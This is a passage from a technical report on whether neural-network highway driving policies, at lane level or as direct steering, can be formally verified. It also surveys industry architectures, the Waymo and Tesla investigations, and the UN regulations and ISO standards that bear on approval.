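2. If the claim overlaps with another car's claim or reservation, it withdraws the claim and stays in its lane.
3. Otherwise it turns the claim into a reservation and moves over. During the lane change it holds reservations in both lanes.
4. When it has arrived, it gives up the reservation in its old lane.

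Claims are necessary because two cars might otherwise move into a middle lane from opposite sides at the same time. The proof shows that no step of the protocol can create overlapping reservations.

This version assumes that every car can determine how much braking distance the others need. In a second version, a car can determine only the size of the others and requests permission by radio from the car behind it in the new lane. Both versions require every car on the road to follow the protocol.

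The researchers express these properties in multi-lane spatial logic, a formal language for statements such as "somewhere ahead, my claim overlaps with another car's reservation". *Proof Theory of a Multi-Lane Spatial Logic* (Linker and Hilscher, 2015) extends the logic to measure distances and proves that no car can change lanes without signalling first. It also shows that the extended logic is undecidable, so no program can settle every question in it automatically. People therefore have to guide some of the proofs, although a computer can check them. *Hybrid Multi-Lane Spatial Logic* (Linker, 2017) gives a computer-checked safety proof, first with restrictive assumptions about the sensors and then with weaker ones.

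The next step is to connect the reservations to real distances. Olderog, Ravn and Wisniewski, in *Linking Spatial and Dynamic Models for Traffic Maneuvers*, replace each abstract condition with a comparison of sensor readings. The car may change lanes only if all of these hold:

- The gap to the vehicle ahead in the new lane is larger than the car's own braking distance.
- The gap to the vehicle behind in the new lane is larger than the longest braking distance of any car.
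- No car on the far side of the new lane is signalling to move into it.

These conditions are at least as strict as the abstract ones, so the safety proof still applies. It also holds if other cars have human drivers, as long as those drivers follow the same rules.

The conditions are extremely cautious. If the fastest cars drive at 50 m/s and brake at 6 m/s², the gap behind has to be 208 metres, about twice what RSS required in the example. To rule out a collision during the lane change, the researchers also assume that the gap ahead, in both lanes, exceeds the braking distance plus the distance the car travels while changing lanes. A car that has settled behind the truck at 22 m/s would need 150 metres, 40 to brake and 110 for a five-second lane change. It normally follows the truck at 44 metres, so it would have to drop back more than 100 metres before it could overtake. A less cautious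 proof would have to account for the truck moving and being unable to stop instantly.

The proof uses only the duration of the lane change, not its exact shape. The steering controller has to guarantee this duration, but the safety proof does not cover that controller, for which the researchers refer to standard methods. Bochmann, Hilscher and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing and verifying controllers for multi-lane traffic maneuvers*, describe safe lane-change controllers as finite state machines, with a limited number of states such as "claiming" and "changing lanes". None of these controllers contains a neural network, but engineers could put one above a verified controller to choose when a lane change is worthwhile. The controller's protocol would then determine whether the change is allowed.

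### From one output to a whole drive

A single check of the network can be enough to verify a lane-level decision, because starting a lane change is either safe or unsafe at that moment. Verifying steering means checking where a long series of commands takes the car, and each command depends on where the previous ones have put it.

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, draw this distinction between proving a property of a network's output and proving a property of the closed loop, which consists of the network and the machine it controls. For the closed loop they use reachability analysis, which calculates all the states the system could be in after each step. Their trick applies to networks with smooth S-shaped units instead of ReLU. The function for such a unit, σ, satisfies the equation

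dσ/dz = σ · (1 − σ)

so the network can take the form of differential equations, like the motion of the machine. Existing programs can then analyse both together. Ivanov and colleagues used this to verify a network that drives an underpowered car up a hill and another that steers a drone past obstacles, but they didn't apply it to road traffic.

The calculated set is always a little too large, and the excess can grow from step to step. If each step widened the set by an extra 5%, it would be 28% too wide after five steps and about 130 times its true width after a hundred. During a five-second lane change, a policy that chooses once a second makes five decisions, while one that steers 20 times a second makes a hundred. The classic controller below a lane-level policy also acts many times a second, but it is a short formula, so programs can usually calculate its effect more accurately.

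### Steering networks in fog, at night and in low sun

The best evidence that direct control can be verified is a September 2026 study by Ghalan and colleagues, which showed that engineers can verify something useful about a network that turns camera images into steering. Their networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units, far more than those in the highway studies above. The networks only steer, a classical controller holds the speed at 20 mph (8.9 m/s), and there is no other traffic.

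To describe fog without listing pixels, they rendered the same view in the driving simulator CARLA twice, once in clear weather and once in fog. They then blended the two images:

image(s) = clear image + s · (fog image − clear image)

Here s is the strength of the fog, from 0 to 1. The set of images now depends on s alone, and the same method works for night and low sun. It didn't work for rain, because the simulator draws rain with random variations.

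The verification program uses bound propagation, which calculates limits on the steering for all values of s at once. Suppose a tiny network outputs max(0, s) − max(0, s − 0.5) for s between 0 and 1. Its true output lies between 0 and 0.5. The simplest method bounds the two terms separately, at 0 to 1 and 0 to 0.5, which gives limits of −0.5 and 1 for the output. These limits are correct but too loose to be useful. Dividing the range of s into 16 pieces and treating each one separately narrows them to 0 and 0.56. Ghalan and colleagues also used 16 pieces, with a more accurate method of calculating the limits.

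They calculated how far fog, darkness or low sun could shift the steering compared with clear weather at many points along two simulated roads, a highway and a city arterial. They certified a network if the average shift along the route could not exceed the 0.84-degree limit described earlier. This certification is not an official approval.

| Road and training images | ReLU units | Fog | Night | Low sun |
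|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear weather only | 5,152 | Stayed in lane, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway, all conditions | 15,456 | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified |
| Arterial, clear weather only | 50,944 | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, all conditions | 101,888 | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, certified |

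The calculation matched the driving tests in 10 of 12 cases and never certified a network that left its lane. In the other two cases, the test drives kept the level of fog or darkness constant along the whole route, whereas the calculation let it vary from point to point. Real fog also varies along a road, so it makes sense to consider this variation. Each calculation took a few minutes, about as long as a simulated drive.

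However, the mathematics guarantees only the average steering shift, not that the car stays in its lane. To relate that shift to the car's position, the limit relies on a constant, the 1.85 seconds that Ghalan and colleagues allow for a steering error. They chose this value to fit the point at which their simulated cars began to leave the highway lane, then used it unchanged on the arterial. A range of values would have given the same highway results, but another car, speed or network could need a different constant.

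Averaging over the route is a bigger weakness because it can hide a run of steering errors. The arterial calculation uses 133 points, spaced 1.6 seconds apart. If the steering were off by 3 degrees at ten consecutive points and correct everywhere else, the average error would be only 0.23 degrees, well below the limit, even though the car would leave its lane in about one second without a correction. The team first tried using the worst single point, but this rejected networks that drove well.

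Two results show that this matters in practice. On the arterial, the network trained in clear weather left its lane in full-strength fog and low sun, although its average shift was only 69% and 37% of the limit, respectively. The calculation still rejected the network, because the shift exceeded the limit at intermediate strengths. Ghalan and colleagues present this as a failure found between the test cases, but the car had failed at full strength, where the average shift was within the limit, so the method may have reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. In low sun, the certified network used its entire margin of 67 centimetres, to within rounding.

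The certificates also don't carry over to motorway speed, because the limit at 30 m/s is only about an eleventh as large.

### Does hierarchy make verification possible?

The evidence supports the claim that hierarchical control can make the thing to be proved smaller and simpler, but not the stronger claim, often made by its supporters, that it makes verification possible. With a lane-level policy such as the Ford agent's, engineers can state a useful property of a single decision. But much of the reduction in size comes from using a list of vehicles instead of images as input, which is also possible with direct control.

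Direct control of speed can also be easy to verify. Prebet and colleagues trained networks that set the acceleration directly, and the envelope reduced proving safety over an unlimited time to checking one decision. In principle, an envelope for steering could do the same, though it would have to account for sideways movement, the road's curvature and the limits of the tyres. None of the studies above provides one for a learned policy.

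A hierarchical design also requires proof that each action means the same thing in the decision proof and in the controller. If the decision proof assumes highway-env's one-second lane change and the real controller takes five seconds, a car closing at 6 m/s comes 24 metres nearer than the proof allows. The cars could then collide even though the decision proof and the controller proof are both correct. Olderog and colleagues describe this link between models as the point where many real projects fail, because software engineers and control engineers don't negotiate it explicitly.

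If the engineers prove the link, they only have to check the new decision network when they retrain the policy in a hierarchical system, because the proof for the controller remains valid. With direct control, they also have to repeat the analysis of the car's movement.

For both designs, verifying a monitor and a fallback is currently easier than training a network that passes verification by itself. The monitor from the single-lane study would work just as well with a much larger network, because it checks only the chosen action. Extending it to lane changes would require a proved envelope for both lanes and a fallback that is safe halfway between them.

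## Highway systems in use and the rules for approving them

Companies with automated cars and trucks on public highways have mostly chosen designs between lane-level and direct control. Typically, a learned planner outputs a trajectory and separate software checks it. The companies explain their reasons fairly openly, but none publishes enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its design.

### Learned planners with a separate check

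Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains why the robotaxi company now prefers a few large models to many specialised modules. A system with separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights becomes too hard to maintain as it grows. Larger models also make better use of data and computing power. Waymo still rejects a single network that turns camera images into steering commands, because it considers such a network's decisions too hard to understand. Its models instead propose trajectories, and an independent layer in the car checks each one against physical limits and traffic laws and can block any that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

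This layer is AI-based, and Waymo mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques, so the proofs for simple hand-written filters don't automatically apply to it.

NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software runs an end-to-end system, which does the core driving, alongside a classical system that adds redundancy and limits. The Alpamayo model runs in the end-to-end system, according to NVIDIA's product page. Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the pairing is meant to make the car "predictable, verifiable and resilient". *NVIDIA's L2++ to L4 strategy*, by the software supplier Spyrosoft, describes an arbiter that picks the safer and more comfortable of two proposed trajectories, and a further safety rule that limits both.

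NVIDIA's software is used in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where a driver has to supervise it. The CLA's top result in Euro NCAP's 2025 safety ratings is weak evidence for NVIDIA's architecture because, as Kani explains, the ratings combine crash protection with functions such as emergency braking and lane-keeping support. They don't measure how well the arbiter chooses between two ways of overtaking a truck.

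Mobileye also combines learned components with explicit rules, including its RSS model. It calls the result a compound AI system and argues that engineers can reach very low failure rates more easily with several redundant parts than with one network. In a safety architecture it published in 2024, a primary component makes a decision, a guardian checks it, and a fallback takes over if the guardian rejects it. The result is wrong only if at least two of the three fail. If each fails with probability ε, the chance of this is about 3ε², or 3 in 100 million for ε = 1 in 10,000. Like Mobileye's earlier calculations, this one assumes that the failures are independent.

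The truck developer Aurora, whose chief scientist Drew Bagnell helped develop DAgger, calls its approach "verifiable AI". One part of its system proposes trajectories and a learned part ranks them, while fixed rules, such as yielding to emergency vehicles, limit the choice. Aurora uses fixed rules because engineers can check them directly, whereas they would have to infer from tests whether a single large network had learned them.

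### Systems built around one network

Tesla switched its highway driving from a hand-written planner to a learned network in late 2024, with versions 12.5.6 and 13 of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD). Version 12 had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city streets with a single network early that year, according to the company's release notes, but the cars kept using the older planner on highways.

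In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, explained the choice. He said engineers would struggle to write rules for many everyday trade-offs, such as whether to drive through a large puddle or briefly use an empty oncoming lane. He also argued that the interfaces between perception, prediction and planning are poorly defined and lose information. These are the standard arguments for end-to-end training, and the puddle example is much like the debris example.

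Elluswamy described the network's output as control commands. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), says in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that FSD projects a path forward. A system could do both. Tesla hasn't published what happens between the network and the steering motor, so calling FSD end-to-end is safer than calling it direct control.

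The British company Wayve also trains its driving system end to end, mainly because it expects a learned system to transfer to new cities and car models without detailed maps or new rules. Nissan plans to use Wayve's software in its driver-assistance system from fiscal year 2027, so Wayve's approach will have to work on highways in consumer cars.

Waabi, which develops driverless trucks, describes its system as a single end-to-end model that people can still interpret and verify. A planner that its founder, Raquel Urtasun, published with colleagues in 2019 is one example of how this could work. Its network scored each position the car could occupy over the next few seconds. The program then sampled trajectories that the car could physically follow and chose the one with the best score. The network also output its vehicle detections, so engineers could inspect both these and the scores. Waabi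 has not disclosed whether its trucks work this way.

| Company | What the learned part hands over | Separate check | Important details not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Trajectory | Yes, AI-based | How often the check rejects a trajectory, and what the car then does |
| NVIDIA | Trajectory | Yes, a classical system and an arbiter | How often the arbiter prefers each system |
| Mobileye | Varies by component | Yes, guardian components and RSS | How independent the failures are on the road |
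| Aurora | Ranking of proposed trajectories | Yes, fixed rules | The full list of rules |
| Tesla | Control commands, by its own account | Not described | Whether a classic controller or filter follows the network |
| Wayve | Not specified for the production system | Not described in detail | The action interface |
| Waabi | Not specified for the production system | Described only in general terms | The basis for calling the system verifiable |

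None of these companies describes its main planner as a network that chooses from a short list of actions such as "change left" and "slower". The lane-level agents in highway-env are therefore useful for research but don't represent current commercial systems. The hierarchy that remains in industry is mostly the separation between planning a trajectory and following it, along with independent checks.

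### Waymo's withdrawal from freeways

Waymo paused passenger rides on all US freeways in November 2026, for the second time that year. Both pauses came after its cars entered construction zones.

The first series of incidents took place in April and May. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) counts 13 in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo paused its freeway service in May and filed a recall in June. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported that the company began to return to freeways in late July.

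On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, police were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them, usually to clear a hazard ahead. Another Waymo car tried to pass the break, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Potter describes both incidents in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

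California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, the department saw an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones with workers and equipment, despite corrective measures taken after May. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which the order didn't cover.

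Waymo filed a recall for the closed lanes on 19 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy and knew of no collisions or injuries in these incidents. A second recall, about officers directing traffic at intersections, followed a collision. Waymo had already completed the software update for that recall. Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, its entire driverless fleet, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

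At the end of November, the freeway service was still suspended. Waymo was still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and offering rides on other streets. Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter notes that it has set no date.

These incidents show a limit of checking trajectories, because a path along an empty closed lane can satisfy every rule about distance, speed and braking. The check helps only if its inputs also show that the lane is closed. Waymo hasn't published whether its cars failed to detect the closures, misinterpreted them, or detected them and made the wrong decision.

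A traffic break poses a similar problem. In a list of vehicle positions and speeds, a patrol car holding back traffic looks much like the slow truck in the running example, and a policy trained to overtake slow vehicles might try to pass it. Waymo's cars have cameras, lidar and radar, which provide far more information than such a list, but the software still has to determine what the patrol car is doing. A lane-level policy that made the same error would choose "change left".

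The second pause also suggests that the first remedy was incomplete. Claims Journal reports a similar problem with stopped school buses, where most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo had installed its intended fix. Engineers can at least read what changed in a hand-written rule, but they have to test a learned planner to find out whether its new behaviour extends to closures that look different from those in the training data. Waymo hasn't disclosed which kind of change it made, so a failure to generalise is only a possible explanation.

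### US investigations of Tesla's system

NHTSA has two main investigations into FSD. Neither is specifically about highways, but both cover problems that matter there.

NHTSA opened the first investigation in October 2024, after crashes in sun glare, dust and other conditions that impair cameras. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically precedes a recall. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the expanded investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

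In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD didn't detect the poor visibility or didn't warn the driver until immediately before the crash. In the additional crashes the agency found in Tesla's responses, the system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update to the warning system might have affected three of the nine crashes. There may have been more than nine, because limitations in Tesla's data prevented it from consistently identifying all such crashes.

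This investigation is poor evidence against end-to-end training because it mostly concerns the cameras and the warnings. Choosing a named manoeuvre wouldn't have helped a car that didn't detect the vehicle ahead, and a modular system that relied only on cameras could fail in the same conditions.

The second investigation began in October 2025 and concerns traffic violations. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries, among an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. Most of the reports involve cars that ran red lights or entered lanes for oncoming traffic, typically at intersections. In some cases, FSD appeared to change into an oncoming lane with little notice to the driver.

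Predictability matters here because a driver who supervises FSD has to notice a wrong manoeuvre in time to stop it. A 1.9-metre-wide car in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane reaches the lane marking about 1.7 seconds into a smooth five-second lane change. If the driver learns of the lane change only from the car's movement, they have that long to recognise the mistake and take the wheel. An announcement three seconds before the lane change would give them 4.7 seconds.

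In *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, a December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, beginning 30 seconds before the first violation. Each timeline must include the system's planned response, including the "target lane of travel", and whether the car indicated this plan to the driver. The agency also asked about conflicts between what the system displayed and what it planned to do.

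Tesla could answer the question about the target lane from the log of a lane-level system. For a network that outputs steering and acceleration, it would need a separate record of the intended path, or would have to rerun the software to reconstruct it. A planned trajectory would usually be enough if it extended into the target lane. The request is therefore easier to meet with a system that makes an explicit plan, though the system need not choose from a short list of manoeuvres.

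Public records of fatal highway crashes contain little technical detail. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports a crash on Route 55 in New Jersey in which a man died. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies further cases in federal filings. Both reports mention redactions.

Saying that "Autopilot or FSD" was engaged doesn't establish which system was driving or whether it caused the crash. Autopilot is the simpler of the two Tesla systems, and it keeps the lane and follows other vehicles. Without the software version, a reader also can't tell whether the car was using a hand-written highway planner or a learned one.

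### Driverless trucks

Aurora began commercial driverless truck runs between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. A few weeks later, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, although the observer wasn't there to drive. By October 2025, the company had reported more than 100,000 driverless miles (about 160,000 km) without a collision attributed to its system.

This record is useful because nearly all of it comes from highways, but it is small. If collisions occur independently, having none in 100,000 miles is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to one every 33,000 miles. The distance is also only about one four-thousandth of the 662 million kilometres per fatal accident mentioned earlier, which is too short to show how often such trucks would cause a death. The count also depends on some judgement about who caused each collision, since Aurora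 includes only those "attributed to its system".

Waabi planned its first driverless runs for the end of 2025 but postponed them. Comparing Waabi's more end-to-end design with Aurora's would require substantial driverless mileage from both companies on similar routes.

More such mileage may come from California. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces rules that allow heavy automated trucks, and ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) quotes Aurora as welcoming the change. The rules also let local officials close emergency zones to automated vehicles, which must then leave or stay out. A vehicle needs a reliable way to receive and obey such an order, whatever its action interface.

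### Why these records don't isolate architecture

Comparing Waymo's record with Tesla's doesn't show whether separate checks are better or worse than a single network, because the two systems differ in many other ways. Waymo combines cameras with lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras. Waymo's passengers don't supervise the car, but Tesla's drivers are supposed to intervene when necessary. Tesla's record therefore also depends on how attentive its drivers are, since an intervention can prevent a crash that would otherwise count against FSD.

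Waymo offered freeway rides in five of its 15 metropolitan areas, while Tesla owners can use FSD on highways across the country. Potter reports that Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but this figure covers all of its driving without a person at the wheel, most of which is not on freeways. It is therefore relevant to the safety of Waymo's service as a whole but is only weak evidence about the safety of its highway lane changes.

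Calculating an incident rate also requires the distance driven. Fifty-eight reported FSD incidents could indicate a serious problem or a rare one, depending on how far the cars drove and how many incidents went unreported. NHTSA asked Tesla for the monthly miles driven with FSD, which would supply part of the missing information.

Tesla's switch from a hand-written highway planner to a learned one could in principle provide a much better comparison, because many of the same cars, with the same cameras, drove the same roads before and after it. Researchers would need the number of crashes and driver interventions per highway mile for each software version, which Tesla has not published. They would also have to account for other changes in the same updates and for drivers becoming more or less attentive.

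### What UN Regulation 157 requires on a highway

Outside the US, many countries approve vehicles under shared UN regulations. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the system drives and a person must be ready to take over on request. It originally applied only up to 60 km/h, but a version in force since January 2023 allows lane changes and speeds up to 130 km/h. The figures below come from the 2023 version and may not all be current, because the Council of the European Union listed the regulation among many up for amendment in June 2026.

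Up to 60 km/h, the regulation specifies the minimum following distance as a time gap that grows with speed, reaching 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, at 60 km/h. Above that speed, the following-distance rules of the country the car is in apply. A policy can meet these requirements with any action interface, and a filter can easily check them.

The requirement for cut-ins is more specific. If a slower vehicle moves into the car's lane, the car has to avoid a collision whenever

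TTC > v_rel / (2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v_rel is the closing speed, and TTC is the time to collision if neither vehicle changes speed. TTC is measured when the other vehicle's wheel is 30 centimetres over the lane marking. Braking at 6 m/s² removes the closing speed in a time of v_rel / (6 m/s²). The first term is half of that, because the gap shrinks at half the original closing speed on average while the car brakes. The 0.35 seconds allow for a delay before full braking. The other vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

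Suppose the car is overtaking in the left lane at 30 m/s and the truck pulls out ahead of it at 22 m/s. At this closing speed of 8 m/s, the limit is 1.02 seconds, or a gap of 8.1 metres. If the gap is larger, the car must not hit the truck. With the values used earlier, RSS classifies any gap under 65 metres as dangerous. The two rules are compatible because the UN formula defines which emergencies the car must be able to handle, while RSS defines a distance it should normally keep.

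For a lane change, the regulation limits how hard the driver behind in the new lane may have to brake. After a short delay, usually 0.4 seconds, braking at no more than 3 m/s² has to be enough to keep that vehicle at least one second of travel behind the car. The required gap is therefore

d = (v_r − v) · 0.4 + (v_r − v)² / (2 · 3) + v · 1

where v is the car's speed and v_r that of the vehicle behind. In the running example, this is 2.4 + 6 + 30 = 38.4 metres. The table compares it with the other rules for the same lane change.

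| Rule | Smallest gap to the faster car |
|---|---|
| De Cooman and Suykens's braking test | 35 m |
| UN Regulation 157 | 38 m |
| MOBIL, with Hoel and colleagues' settings | 66 m |
| RSS, with a response time of one second | 101 m |

If the faster car is 45 metres back, the UN rule would allow the car to pull out in front of it, but MOBIL would not. A lane change that meets the legal minimum can therefore still be uncomfortable for the driver behind, who may have to brake at 3 m/s² and end up with a gap of only one second.

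The regulation defines a lane change by what the car visibly does. The procedure starts when the indicator comes on, and the manoeuvre starts when a front tyre touches the lane marking. An inspector can therefore test a direct policy without knowing anything about its network. But the system must switch on the indicator and check the gap before the car moves over, so it needs advance information that a lane change is coming. A lane-level action provides this information directly, and a trajectory does if it extends far enough. A policy that outputs only the next steering angle needs an additional output for its intended lane changes, and engineers have to show that this output matches the car's later movement.

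### Driver assistance under UN Regulation 171

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. It deals more with the driver than Regulation 157 does, requiring the system to monitor whether the driver is paying attention and keep the driver informed about its manoeuvres. A later version of the regulation allows the system to start lane changes on highways by itself.

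Named manoeuvres make it easier to inform the driver, because the display can show "changing left" as soon as the policy selects that manoeuvre. In vision-language-action models, the words may not match the trajectory, so the manufacturer would need evidence from tests that they do.

### The global rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for vehicles that drive themselves. The rules consist of a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement, whose members include the US and China, and a parallel UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals.

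The second text was not yet in force in early December 2026. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it as draft Regulation No. 185. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had announced entry into force within about a month, which is inconsistent with the six-month objection period. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft covers passenger and goods vehicles of all sizes, so it applies to both robotaxis and driverless trucks.

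The texts require evidence of safe driving but don't prescribe a design. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the required evidence as virtual tests, track tests and road tests, plus monitoring once the vehicles are in use. UN News adds that manufacturers must show that their simulators are credible and that the system drives at least as well as a competent human. The car must also record safety-relevant data.

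According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, an active system performs all the tactical functions, such as choosing a lane, and all the operational functions, such as steering. The manufacturer therefore has to show that the two levels are safe together, and can't get the lane decisions approved by assuming that the steering controller works.

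The requirement for credible simulation may be harder to meet with direct control. A simulator that doesn't model tyre slip can be adequate for testing a policy's decisions about when to change lanes, as long as the controller's real lane changes take about as long as the simulated ones. If the network steers the car itself, the test also has to measure its steering, and a simulator without tyre slip can't fully do that.

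The motoring federation FIA supports the rules, but in its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), its advocacy director cautions that they are the beginning of a framework and not a "definitive validation of this technology". The authorities that apply the rules will have to interpret phrases such as "competent human driver" and decide how much evidence is enough.

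In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards. Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit of the company's certification the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The audit covers, among other things, which federal standards Tesla considered inapplicable. The federal standards mainly concern equipment such as brakes and mirrors, so compliance with them doesn't show that a planner chooses safe gaps.

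### Four safety standards

Manufacturers often build their safety case on technical standards. Each of the four main ones deals with a different part of the problem.

**ISO 26262** covers hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction, for example when a computer fault makes the car steer left. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how well people could control it. The rating determines how strict the development process must be, from level A to level D.

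The standard also lets engineers divide a strict requirement between two independent components. They can develop a complex planner under ordinary quality management and a simple checker to level D, provided that the checker alone can prevent the hazard. This is a strong practical reason for the checkers in commercial systems, because few engineers would want to develop a network with billions of parameters to level D. But the components don't count as independent if both rely on the same perception software.

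Kani reports that NVIDIA's DriveOS 6.0 conforms to level D. DriveOS is the operating system, so its certification doesn't establish that a network running on it makes good lane decisions.

**ISO 21448** covers hazards caused by inadequacies in a system's design or abilities rather than by a malfunction. An example is a car that enters a closed lane while all its components are working as designed. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such behaviour, reduce the known hazards and search for unknown ones. Limiting the car to a short list of manoeuvres makes this search easier in one respect, because engineers can test each manoeuvre under many conditions. It can also add hazards, for example if the car cannot shift slightly to avoid debris.

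**ISO/PAS 8800**, published in December 2024, adds requirements for AI components. It covers, among other things, whether the training data represent the conditions in which the car will drive and how engineers test and monitor a trained model. The data for a lane-level policy have to cover decisions in traffic. A policy that steers also needs examples of recovery from small steering errors, which ordinary recordings rarely contain.

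**UL 4600** describes what a safety case for an automated vehicle should include. It does not require a particular technology or set a maximum crash rate. A manufacturer could apply it to a single network but would have to support broad claims about that network mostly with test results. With a separate checker, the manufacturer can make narrower claims, such as that the checker blocks every lane change into a gap shorter than the minimum, and can prove some of them.

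### Which designs make approval easier

None of these regulations or standards requires hierarchical or direct control, but they affect the choice because some of the required evidence is easier to produce with certain designs.

| What a manufacturer may have to show | Do named manoeuvres help? | Does a separate checker help? |
|---|---|---|
| The car keeps a safe following distance | Hardly | Yes, it can compare every gap with the limit |
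| The gap is large enough before a lane change | Yes, they identify when the rule applies | Yes, it can refuse the lane change |
| The indicator or display announces a lane change in time | Yes, if the car carries out the named manoeuvre | Only if it also checks the announcement |
| What the car intended before a crash | Yes, for the target lane | Partly, through its record of rejected plans |
| The car recognises closed lanes | No | Only if it has its own way of detecting them |
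| The car drives as well as a competent human | Not by themselves | Partly, by preventing some mistakes |

A planned trajectory offers many of the same benefits as a named manoeuvre. Software can derive the target lane from it, switch on the indicator and check the whole path against the gap rules. This may be partly why so many companies have chosen trajectories, although they mostly cite performance and safety.

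UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to assess whether each software update affects an existing approval. As with formal proofs, manufacturers have to repeat less of this work if engineers retrain the planner without changing the steering controller or the checker.
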